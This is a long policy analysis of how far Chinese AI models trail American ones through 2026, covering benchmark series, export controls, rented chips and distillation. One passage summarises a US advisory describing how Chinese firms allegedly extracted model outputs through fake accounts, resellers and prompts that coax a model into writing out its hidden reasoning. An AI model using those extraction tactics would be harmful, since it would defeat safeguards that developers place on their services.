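His figure is plausible, but the gap depends on the kind of hacking. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on CAISI's hacking scale, and K3 was better than GLM-5.2, so K3 should be at most about five months behind on that scale. On the long attacks for which UK AISI had matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5, the upper limit is nearly eight months.

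Amodei's May estimate of six to twelve months was about the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios compared it with Moonshot's release of K3, a rival to American models, ten weeks later, which makes him look badly wrong. But on ExploitBench, the strongest American models reached the highest level of attack on about half the tasks, and K3 never reached it. His range may be too long for hacking in general, but K3's wins in web design are weak evidence about it.

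K3 also revived the question of whether large numbers of chips were worth the money. The Decoder noted that R1 had set off the same argument, and quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying, "Nobody in the world knows what happens next."

### Two rankings that moved in opposite directions

K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had both come out in the first days of September. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the newspaper that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

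K3 fell six places without becoming less capable. Its rank depends on how many models score higher, not on how much higher they score, so a company that releases three stronger models pushes it down three places. Some of the fall may also have come from new tests, since Artificial Analysis replaced those in its index in early September, as Tom's Hardware noted.

The gap on LiveBench kept narrowing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the year before GLM-5.2, 9 per cent in May, 6 per cent in June and 3 per cent in October, when DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was close behind Anthropic's best model. China Daily, the Chinese state's English-language newspaper, called October's gap the lowest on record in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and said that other Chinese developers were increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances.

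Talk of China catching up continued after the releases that scaling01 had expected to end it. The percentage gap on a test can shrink while the time lag stays the same if the test is running out of hard questions. The 3 per cent gap and K3's ninth place could both be correct, but neither measures the time lag.

### Late November

Reporting at the end of November pointed the other way. Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. One person familiar with the matter said the launch could slip to early 2027 or later. Moonshot had released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expected the six-month interval between releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power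 abroad, which could delay K4 until mid-2027. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and did not estimate the lag.

The nine-month estimate comes from Tom's Hardware, which wrote on 27 November that the lag could grow from between three and six months to an estimated nine if the defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further. It did not explain how it arrived at the number. On Raschka's index, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. By a rough calculation, the lag would reach nine months at the start of June 2027 if no Chinese company released anything better before then. That is possible if the next better model is K4 in mid-2027, but a good GLM-5.5 in the spring, or a strong model from DeepSeek or Alibaba, would prevent it.

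The same article supports its case with a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The figure comes from Barry and covers only hacking. GLM-5.3 must have matched an earlier model, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, a month after GLM-5.3 came out. The lag was already that long in the summer, so the figure isn't evidence that the gap widened in the autumn.

Several estimates from early December 2026 put the US lead at six to seven months, but they are less independent than they look. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's average of seven months and finds that most other estimates are close to it. Epoch's data end in December 2025, so its average describes the three years before K3, not the lead in December 2026.

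### Is the lag shrinking?

Several series repeat more or less the same comparison, and in all but one of them the last reading is the lowest.

| Series | Readings |
|---|---|
| Lag on the ECI, counted from the nearest weaker American model | 4 months (Jul 2025), over 9 (Dec 2025), 5.3 (Jul 2026) |
| Raschka's fixed index, lag at release | 130 days (R1, Jan 2025), 95 (K3, Jul 2026), 64 (K3.1 Pro, Nov 2026) |
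| UK AISI, open models in hacking | 6 to 10 months (early 2025), 4 to 7 (Jun 2026) |
| CAISI, overall ability | About 8 months (Apr 2026), about 6 (Jun 2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | 10–15% (average of the previous year), 9% (May 2026), 6% (Jun), 3% (Oct) |

CAISI's two estimates come from different sets of tests, and the ceiling on LiveBench scores distorts Bloomberg's percentages. That leaves the other three series for tracking how the estimates have moved.

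Raschka's numbers make the clearest case for a shrinking lag. He counts the days from the release of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well to the publication of the open model's weights. K3's lag is 95 days, measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in late April, and R1's is 130 days, measured from o1-preview. He uses one version of the index throughout, so later changes to the tests cannot distort the result. Like any count from the nearest stronger model, however, his method tends to underestimate the lag. His count for K3 ends on 27 July, when the weights came out, eleven days after the model was announced. Counting to the announcement would cut K3's lag to 84 days and make the decline less steady, since K3.1 Pro's lag is 64 days. The trend also rests on only three releases.

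Tang's forecast came true by his measure. K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, the successor to the model Tang and Musk had argued about, within the year, although it came from Moonshot, not Zhipu. The late November Artificial Analysis index, however, put K3.1 Pro 18 points behind Fable 5.2. On Raschka's fixed index, K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Fable 5.2 scores 368.

The ECI shows no such decline. The lag was shorter in July 2026 than at the end of 2025 but longer than in July 2025, and all three values are within the four to fourteen months that Epoch found for 2023 to 2025. With K3, the lag was a month or two shorter than the seven-month average, which could be the start of a trend. But the average covers every day, including the long waits between Chinese releases, while K3's figure is for its first day, so some of the difference would exist even without a trend.

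Hacking falls between the two. UK AISI's older and newer ranges overlap, and Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of the newer one. Different tests could explain that, but the improvement is modest at best.

Forecasts from these data disagree just as much. scaling01's trend lines on the ECI never meet, while Mozilla's imply that open models would catch up with closed ones in the summer of 2027. Mozilla used measurements by the non-profit METR, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured in the time a skilled person needs. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models are 4.4 months behind, which is 4.4 / 5.5, or 0.8, of a doubling. They gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 of a doubling, each month, so they would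 draw level in a little under eleven months. Small errors in either doubling time would move that date by many months, and Mozilla's technology chief has described its report as partly advocacy.

scaling01 looked for the moment when Chinese progress sped up and found that, on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. Correcting for the index's ceiling did not remove the effect. One explanation is that developers find it easier to follow a path that others have already shown to work. Chinese companies may also have trained for the skills that the index tests, or learned from American models' outputs. scaling01 adds that the analysis covers only the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, whose bets happened to pay off, and that the period may simply have been a lucky one.

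The evidence suggests that the Chinese lag in general ability was probably a month or two shorter in mid-2026 than its earlier average, and that it shrank more in web design and office work. The evidence does not show parity at any point since R1. No measurement yet shows the gap widening towards nine months, although the delays at Zhipu and Moonshot make such widening more likely than it was in the summer.

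Headlines have shifted far more than the measured estimates. DW wrote in July 2026 that China had gone from up to five years behind to just a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye", but no measured series shows a lag close to five years. Qian thinks many people are still reacting to the shock of R1 and keep hearing that China is catching up, although evaluations over the past year have consistently found it behind.

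Part of the reason is that most articles about the lag appear when a Chinese model comes out, which is when the lag is shortest. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. At the end of 2025, the passage of time alone had added five months to the lag on the ECI.

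## Why has the gap lasted, and what does it show about chip export controls?

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, while the gap in computing power has grown much wider. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Nvidia chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. By December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that the leading American developers had about sixteen times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Amodei counted chips and ChinaTalk counted computing power, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the models' lag has not grown with the shortage of computing power, and people who disagree about export controls mostly disagree about why.

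### How many months a chip shortage should cost

Amodei's cost estimates allow a rough calculation. Each year developers need less computing power to train a model of a given quality, by some factor a. The follower's own computing power also grows, by a factor g. If the leader has R times as much computing power, the follower can match a model that the leader trains today after L years, when a^L × g^L = R. Solving for L gives

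L = ln R / ln(a × g)

Amodei guessed that a is about 4. If Chinese computing power also doubles every year, a × g is 8, and a sixteenfold disadvantage means a 16-month delay.

Chinese chip factories are even further behind than Chinese AI developers. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an analysis of product roadmaps which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study which estimated that America would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls.

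| Comparison | American advantage (R) | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Major US companies and DeepSeek, in chips (Amodei, January 2025) | 2–3 times | 4–6 months |
| US and Chinese AI sectors under tighter controls (cited by Anthropic) | 11 times | 14 months |
| Leading US and Chinese developers (ChinaTalk, December 2026) | 16 times | 16 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 (cited by Anthropic) | 25 times | 19 months |
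| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2027 (cited by Anthropic) | 50 times | 23 months |

The estimated lag depends heavily on the assumed growth in Chinese computing power. A sixteenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of 24 months if that power did not grow, and 12 months if it quadrupled every year. Amodei's factor of four also includes better chips, which Chinese companies can't freely buy, so the formula may understate their lag. But American companies have far more paying customers and spend more of their computing power on serving them, so they have less left for training than the ratios suggest.

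Under the formula, Epoch's average lag of seven months corresponds to a computing disadvantage of about 3.4 times. Chinese developers have therefore performed as if they had nearly a third of the American computing power, when they have perhaps a sixteenth. This difference, a factor of almost five, still needs an explanation.

Huawei's output is small mainly because of controls on chip-making tools. Anthropic attributes it to China's lack of the most advanced lithography machines and its inability to make fast memory in large quantities. Controls on finished chips would hurt China much less if Huawei could replace the chips Nvidia is barred from selling there. Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its large chip programmes years before the controls and still has little to show for them. That is a fair account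 of the past, but the 2027 figure comes from companies' plans, and Huawei's share could fall even if its output rose, because Nvidia's is growing so fast. The comparison also omits other Chinese chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

### Skipping the failed experiments

A follower can save computing power because it knows what has already worked. According to Amodei, research and failed attempts use far more of a company's chips than the final training run does. When OpenAI showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, other developers learned that the idea was worth funding. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

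If a leading company spent four fifths of its computing power on experiments and a follower could skip all of them, the follower would need only a fifth as much computing power, which would explain about all of the remaining factor. No follower can skip them all, because companies publish results but often keep their methods secret. DeepSeek, for example, had to work out for itself how to train R1. But the advantage could still be large. Nobody has measured it well, because companies don't disclose how they divide their computing power.

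Knowing what has already worked helps a follower only until it catches up. That fits Epoch's finding that no Chinese model has ever led its index, though a lasting chip shortage would produce the same pattern.

DeepSeek also benefited from releasing R1 when all companies were still spending little on reasoning training. Amodei expected that advantage to disappear as spending grew. The lag on Epoch's index did lengthen in the second half of 2025, but it shortened again in 2026.

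### What distillation can and cannot copy

Distillation lets a follower train directly on a stronger model's answers, which gives it more than the knowledge that something works. American complaints about it go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

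The most detailed accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and wrote that distillation was the core of their development strategy. The table combines CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

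| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, with 18 American models including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate Anthropic's programming tool |
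| StepFun | Copying of reasoning and programming skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

According to the agencies, the companies created fake accounts, spread their requests over many channels and bought access through resellers that hide who the customer is. Some asked a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to reconstruct reasoning that the American company keeps hidden.

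The agencies claimed that distillation shortens development considerably but did not say by how many months. Judging by the reported quantities, it probably matters mainly late in training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a tenth of one per cent of that. They would add almost nothing to a model's general knowledge but could help a great deal in post-training, which relies on a much smaller set of good examples.

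The release dates also suggest that K3 was not built from Fable 5's answers alone. Moonshot announced K3 five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. That could have been enough time to refine K3 with Fable 5's answers, but hardly enough to train a model of its size from scratch. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, as saying that distillation alone cannot explain K3's results.

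Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave two further signs of distillation in an interview with the council: K3 often identifies itself as Claude, and its language resembles that of Fable 5. Both are weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because the web is full of text that Claude wrote. The agencies' description of particular requests and accounts would be much stronger evidence if outsiders could examine the logs.

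The agencies also pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. That data may have cost little. At $15 per million output tokens, a typical price for a leading American model, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. The larger omission is what American companies spent on the models that produced the data.

The denials came more from the Chinese government than from the companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use on Chinese models. The ministry also accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures. Its response disputed the scale of distillation but defended the practice, which leaves open how much took place. Mao Ning,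 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, credited China's progress to self-reliance.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web, and Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The closest any of them has come to a denial is DeepSeek's earlier statement that it did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models to V3's training data. The agencies' allegation covers the same period.

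American companies could block more distillation, but doing so could make their services worse for legitimate customers. Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that companies' monitoring for misuse has had mixed success and that they have to weigh it against easy access for customers (Toner 2026). The agencies suggested that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

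Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory, "The Chinese distil our models, and they can never get ahead of us," according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. "Never" is too strong, because although a company that only copied could not lead, one that saves chips by copying some skills can use them for its own research.

### Rented and smuggled chips

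Since October 2023, US rules have barred companies from exporting advanced AI chips to other countries for entities based in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rules did not expressly cover renting computing time to these entities. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import. According to McGuire, the White House claimed that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

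Smuggling adds to this, but its total size is unknown. In January 2025 Amodei argued that smugglers could hide about $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Anthropic reports that prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At the roughly $20,000 a chip implied by Amodei's figures, that would pay for up to 125,000 chips, two and a half times DeepSeek's reported stock, though the real number would be lower because servers contain much more than AI chips. The case is mixed evidence for Amodei's argument, since investigators did find the trade but it was larger than the amount he thought easy to hide.

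Rented chips reduce the Chinese disadvantage, but they don't explain the missing factor of five, because ChinaTalk's sixteen-to-one ratio already includes them. Smuggled chips could explain part of that factor if the ratio undercounts them.

### Doing more with less

Another explanation is that a shortage of chips has made Chinese developers unusually efficient. A week before K3 appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese companies had too little computing power to truly reach the frontier. After the release, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind called this a mistake, The Decoder reports. She pointed out that Moonshot had built Mooncake, its own system for running its models for users, because it lacked chips. She argued that a small company with good judgement can reduce the computing power needed for a frontier model. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel agreed that strong research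 had made up for much of Moonshot's shortage, but said that Chinese companies can also easily rent chips abroad.

Anthropic objects that discovering more efficient methods itself takes computing power, because researchers have to test many ideas to find a few that work. Amodei had earlier denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, because he thought the company was not much more constrained by resources than its American rivals.

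Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if Chinese companies find more of them than American companies do and keep them private. DeepSeek published its methods, and Amodei expected American companies to adopt any they had not already found. Shared gains improve everyone's models and leave the gap between countries about the same. K3 is not a clear example of efficiency, because it is very large and uses many tokens. Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor, doubted that it was cheap to run.

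### One number, four conclusions

Using the lag to argue for a chip policy requires an assumption about what the lag would have been under a different policy. People who make different assumptions can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate.

| The lag looks | Conclusion | Who argues this way | Assumption about other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | The controls have failed, so sell the chips | Jensen Huang of Nvidia | Chinese models would be about as close without controls |
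| Short | Close the loopholes | Anthropic, McGuire | Chinese models stay close because of American chips and outputs |
| Long | The controls work, so keep them | Amodei after R1 | Chinese models would be closer without controls |
| Long | Selling some chips is safe | Supporters of chip sales to China | More chips would not close the gap |

Huang told an audience in Taipei in May 2025 that the controls had failed. Nvidia had lost much of its Chinese business, and he argued that Chinese companies had responded by building their own chips. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, who doesn't share Huang's commercial interest in selling chips, read the shrinking gap on LiveBench as a reason to doubt America's long-term supremacy. Lea's conclusion is compatible with Huang's, but it is weak evidence about the controls, since the gap would also shrink if they were slowing China and something else were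 helping it more.

Amodei's essay on DeepSeek is the fullest defence of the controls from the period just after R1. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have those chips. If Chinese companies got millions of chips too, both countries would have such AI, and he feared that China could concentrate more of it on military uses. If Chinese companies couldn't get them, the United States and its allies would be ahead, at least for a time, and might use AI to build better AI and keep their lead. He therefore thought that the controls had to keep China from getting millions of chips, and that they had not been shown to fail just because DeepSeek had obtained a few tens of thousands.

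Amodei also argued that denying chips to a rival becomes more valuable as each chip produces more intelligence. But efficiency also makes the controls harder to enforce. When a few tens of thousands of chips are enough for a model seven to ten months behind the frontier, officials have to catch much smaller shipments to keep the rival further back. Amodei's answer is that frontier models will keep needing more chips, which is plausible as long as companies keep spending more.

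In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two versions of 2028. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, cuts off China's access to rented chips and deters distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheaper, and widely used in poorer countries. Anthropic doesn't explain how it derived the 12 to 24 months, but the range is close to the 14 to 23 months that the formula gives for the paper's computing power figures. The forecast thus assumes that blocking rentals, smuggling and distillation would remove nearly everything that has kept the lag short. If the lag has also been short because followers can avoid repeating the leaders' failed experiments, Chinese models would stay closer than Anthropic forecasts.

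Anthropic has a stake in this question because Chinese developers compete with it and, by its own account, copy its models. It also buys huge numbers of the chips. Nvidia, which sells them, has at least as plain an interest in opposing the controls. Each company uses the lag to illustrate a position it holds for other reasons, and could keep that position if the estimate changed. Amodei defended the controls when he put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind, and his company called for stricter ones when it put the lead at "at least several months". A chip seller could likewise argue that the ban is useless if the gap is small, or that sales are harmless if it is large.

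### The chip decisions of 2025 and 2026

When Amodei wrote in January 2025, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with US export rules. The H20 is weak for training but good at running finished models, and Amodei wanted it banned. In April the Trump administration required a licence for it, which stopped the sales, but in July it promised to grant the licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal by calling the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and arguing that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. His argument relied on the gap between chips and did not need an estimate of how many months Chinese models were behind.

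In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls within the Commerce Department, formally changed its policy on 15 January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It began deciding licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register cover supplies for American customers, the buyer's security procedures and independent testing of the chips in the United States, but not how far behind Chinese models are. According to reports in July 2026, few chips had been sold under the new policy, so the H200 can't have had much effect on the Chinese models released that summer.

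The rules on rented computing power, by contrast, became stricter. The bureau published an interim rule on 19 November 2026 that took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in several other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

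The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. That is about 330 advanced Nvidia chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. DeepSeek trained V3 in about eight weeks on 2,048 H800 chips, which total roughly 32 million units. A cluster just under the limit would need about five months for the same run, and much longer for a model the size of K3.

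The limit replaces a weaker test. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau previously required a licence when a Chinese company used over half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company could therefore rent 49 per cent of a very large data centre without a licence. The new limit is an absolute amount of computing power, and it applies to the combined total of linked data centres that share work. Chinese companies might still avoid the limit by spreading small experiments over many unconnected data centres, and experiments use most of a developer's computing power.

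The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The bureau had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it restrict such rentals. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts that the bureau has authority for everything in the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and gives no estimate of the American lead. Rush Doshi, who advised President Biden on China, attributed the timing to a scandal at Nvidia, VOA reports. Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once ran Megaspeed, a Singapore company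 that rents chips to Chinese customers and is suspected of smuggling them (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). Doshi is only guessing at the motive, but the rule does address the loopholes that Anthropic had listed in May and that the White House had complained about after K3.

### What would tell the readings apart

Measuring how chip export controls affect the lag would require knowing how large it would be if China could buy any chip. Nobody can observe that, and Epoch's estimates don't allow a before-and-after comparison either, because they begin in 2023 and the first broad controls date from October 2022.

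If a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese companies back, those that rent large clusters abroad should be closer to the frontier than equally talented ones that use only domestic chips. This is hard to check because companies that train on banned chips have a strong reason to hide it. Comparing a model's skills is easier. A shortage should hurt most in skills that need a huge first stage of training, and least in those a model can learn by copying an American model's answers. Moonshot's K3 fits this pattern because it is strong in web design and office work but weak in advanced mathematics. However, the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had focused on the skills that sell.

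The comparison is harder because a company that buys chips has to install them, run experiments, train a model and test it before anyone can measure a lag. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek was still training V3 on H800s more than a year later. The lag at the end of 2026 therefore partly reflects the chips that Chinese companies had in 2024 and 2025, when the shortage was much smaller. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that he expected the gap between American and Chinese clusters to grow greatly with the next generation of chips. Under the formula, the two- to threefold disadvantage he saw then would produce a lag of four to six months, which is about what several 2026 estimates found. The effect of a sixteenfold disadvantage would appear later.

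Defenders of the controls can explain a short lag by saying that the effect is still to come. This is reasonable for 2026, but without a date they could use it to excuse any result. Anthropic did name a date, 2028, but its forecast depends on Washington closing the loopholes, which officials rarely do completely.

The November rule comes closer to testing whether the controls work. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by about 17 February 2027, to continue. Chinese models released in the first half of 2027 will still have trained largely on chips rented under the old rules. If the controls matter as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese releases should become less frequent after that, and by 2028 the lag should exceed its earlier range of four to fourteen months. Huang's claim that the controls don't work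 would look much stronger if Chinese models stayed within about six months of the frontier through 2028 with access to rented chips actually cut off.

Even that test will be hard to interpret, because American companies are also strengthening their defences against distillation, which would lengthen the lag, and any large sales of H200s would shorten it. Officials could make these effects easier to separate by publishing how many H200s reach China and how much rented computing power they license. The bureau will have both figures from its licence applications.

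## How has the lead been used to argue for racing and lighter regulation?

Export controls aim to slow Chinese developers, but American officials also cite the lead when they argue about rules for American ones. In June 2026 David Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race to China if it created "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. His reason was that the country was "only six to nine months ahead", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. The argument has three premises:

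- The American lead is small.
- Safety rules cost American developers time.
- Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that the rules prevent.

### Where the estimate enters

One can write the argument as an inequality. Let Δp be the amount by which a rule raises the chance that China takes the lead, H the harm if it does, and B the harm that the rule prevents. The rule does more harm than good if

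Δp × H > B

The same delay is riskier when the US lead is shorter, so the size of the lead affects how much a rule raises the chance of losing it. That increase also depends on how long the rule holds companies up, and no benchmark measures this delay or the harm that the rule prevents. If a rule raises the chance of losing the lead by one percentage point, for example, losing it would have to be more than 100 times as bad as the harm prevented for the rule to be a net harm.

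A shorter lag also strengthens the case against American rules that keep dangerous abilities off the market, because those rules give protection for less time. American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its model's weights, as Axios pointed out after Kimi K3. If Chinese open-weight models are six months behind, such a rule gives about six months of protection. Even a few months can be worth having if defenders use them to repair their software. The argument applies much less to rules against accidents inside American companies, since a Chinese release doesn't make those accidents any less harmful.

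### Trump and Vance after DeepSeek-R1

In a speech to House Republicans in Florida on 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American technology companies. He reminded his audience that he had revoked Joe Biden's "destructive" AI regulations the week before, according to The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’*. Townhall quotes him as promising to "unleash our tech companies". He also saw some good news in R1, since American companies might get the same results for less money.

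Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune the next day, thought R1 had surprised the administration as much as investors. If so, R1 gave Trump a new reason for a decision he had already made.

Two weeks later, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance called the United States the leader in AI and said that its success was "no accident", because an "open regulatory environment" had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

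Vance also said that the companies asking for safety rules are very often the ones that already dominate the market, and that governments should ask who benefits. If he is right, that would be a reason for caution about such rules regardless of the size of the US lead over China.

### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House made winning the AI race official policy. The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, as America won the space race. According to the introduction, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages.

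By that definition, the lag in months is a poor measure of who is winning. The space race is also a loose comparison, because the moon landing ended it and AI has no obvious finish line. The need to win an AI race can therefore become a permanent reason to reject rules.

In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the policy database AGORA reproduces in full, the White House told federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider limiting AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective. It also ordered a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had begun under Biden. It described Biden's executive order as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which suggests that American companies had never worked under such a regime. Biden's rules are therefore unlikely to explain how close DeepSeek had come.

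The White House also told CAISI to publish evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and to look for security flaws, including hidden backdoors, in foreign AI systems that American businesses and infrastructure might use. These studies were to cover the abilities of American and rival systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition. CAISI's later estimates of the lag therefore belong to a programme meant to win that competition. This helps explain why the department's press releases present them as victories, though it doesn't make the estimates wrong.

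Other parts of the plan respond to Chinese models. The White House asked intelligence agencies and other departments to collect information on foreign frontier projects. It encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models, because such models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value".

In one passage the White House used the lead as a reason to test American models. It argued that because America leads, the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. It therefore asked CAISI to work with the models' developers to test them for national security risks. On this reasoning, testing shows the government which risks to prepare for, and the lead gives it time to prepare.

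### Sacks's estimates in months

Sacks first estimated the lead in the week of the market fall, when he told Fox News that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, released about four months earlier, and that the American lead was therefore three to six months (*China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). He repeated the range at an Amazon Web Services event on 10 June 2025, where he warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*, Reuters).

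| Date | Sacks's view of the lead | What he argued |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 6 months | American data centres are important |
| June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Too much regulation could damage innovation |
| June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | An "FDA for AI" could lose the race |
| July 2026 | It could "evaporate" | No federal approval of models before release, no bans on data centres |

Sacks's figures were reasonable when he gave them. The lag on the ECI was about four months in July 2025, and CAISI put it at about eight months in May 2026. But his estimate of the lead grew by three months between June 2025 and June 2026, and his view of regulation did not soften. If a small lead is a reason to avoid rules, that reason should weaken a little as the lead grows. Sacks could answer that a nine-month lead is still too small, but he would then need to explain how large a lead would be enough.

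Sacks also chose the smallest of the American leads. The White House later clarified that he had meant only AI models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. The lead in models is the right one for judging a delay to a model's release, but the lead in chips matters more to whether China could stay ahead after overtaking. At the same event, however, Sacks played down the danger of chip smuggling, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*.

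### The warning after Kimi K3

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Sacks called its results "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He blamed politicians and officials who were banning new data centres, adding state regulations and pushing for federal agencies to approve frontier models in advance. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as favouring "permissionless innovation" instead, with specific risks handled "in a targeted way".

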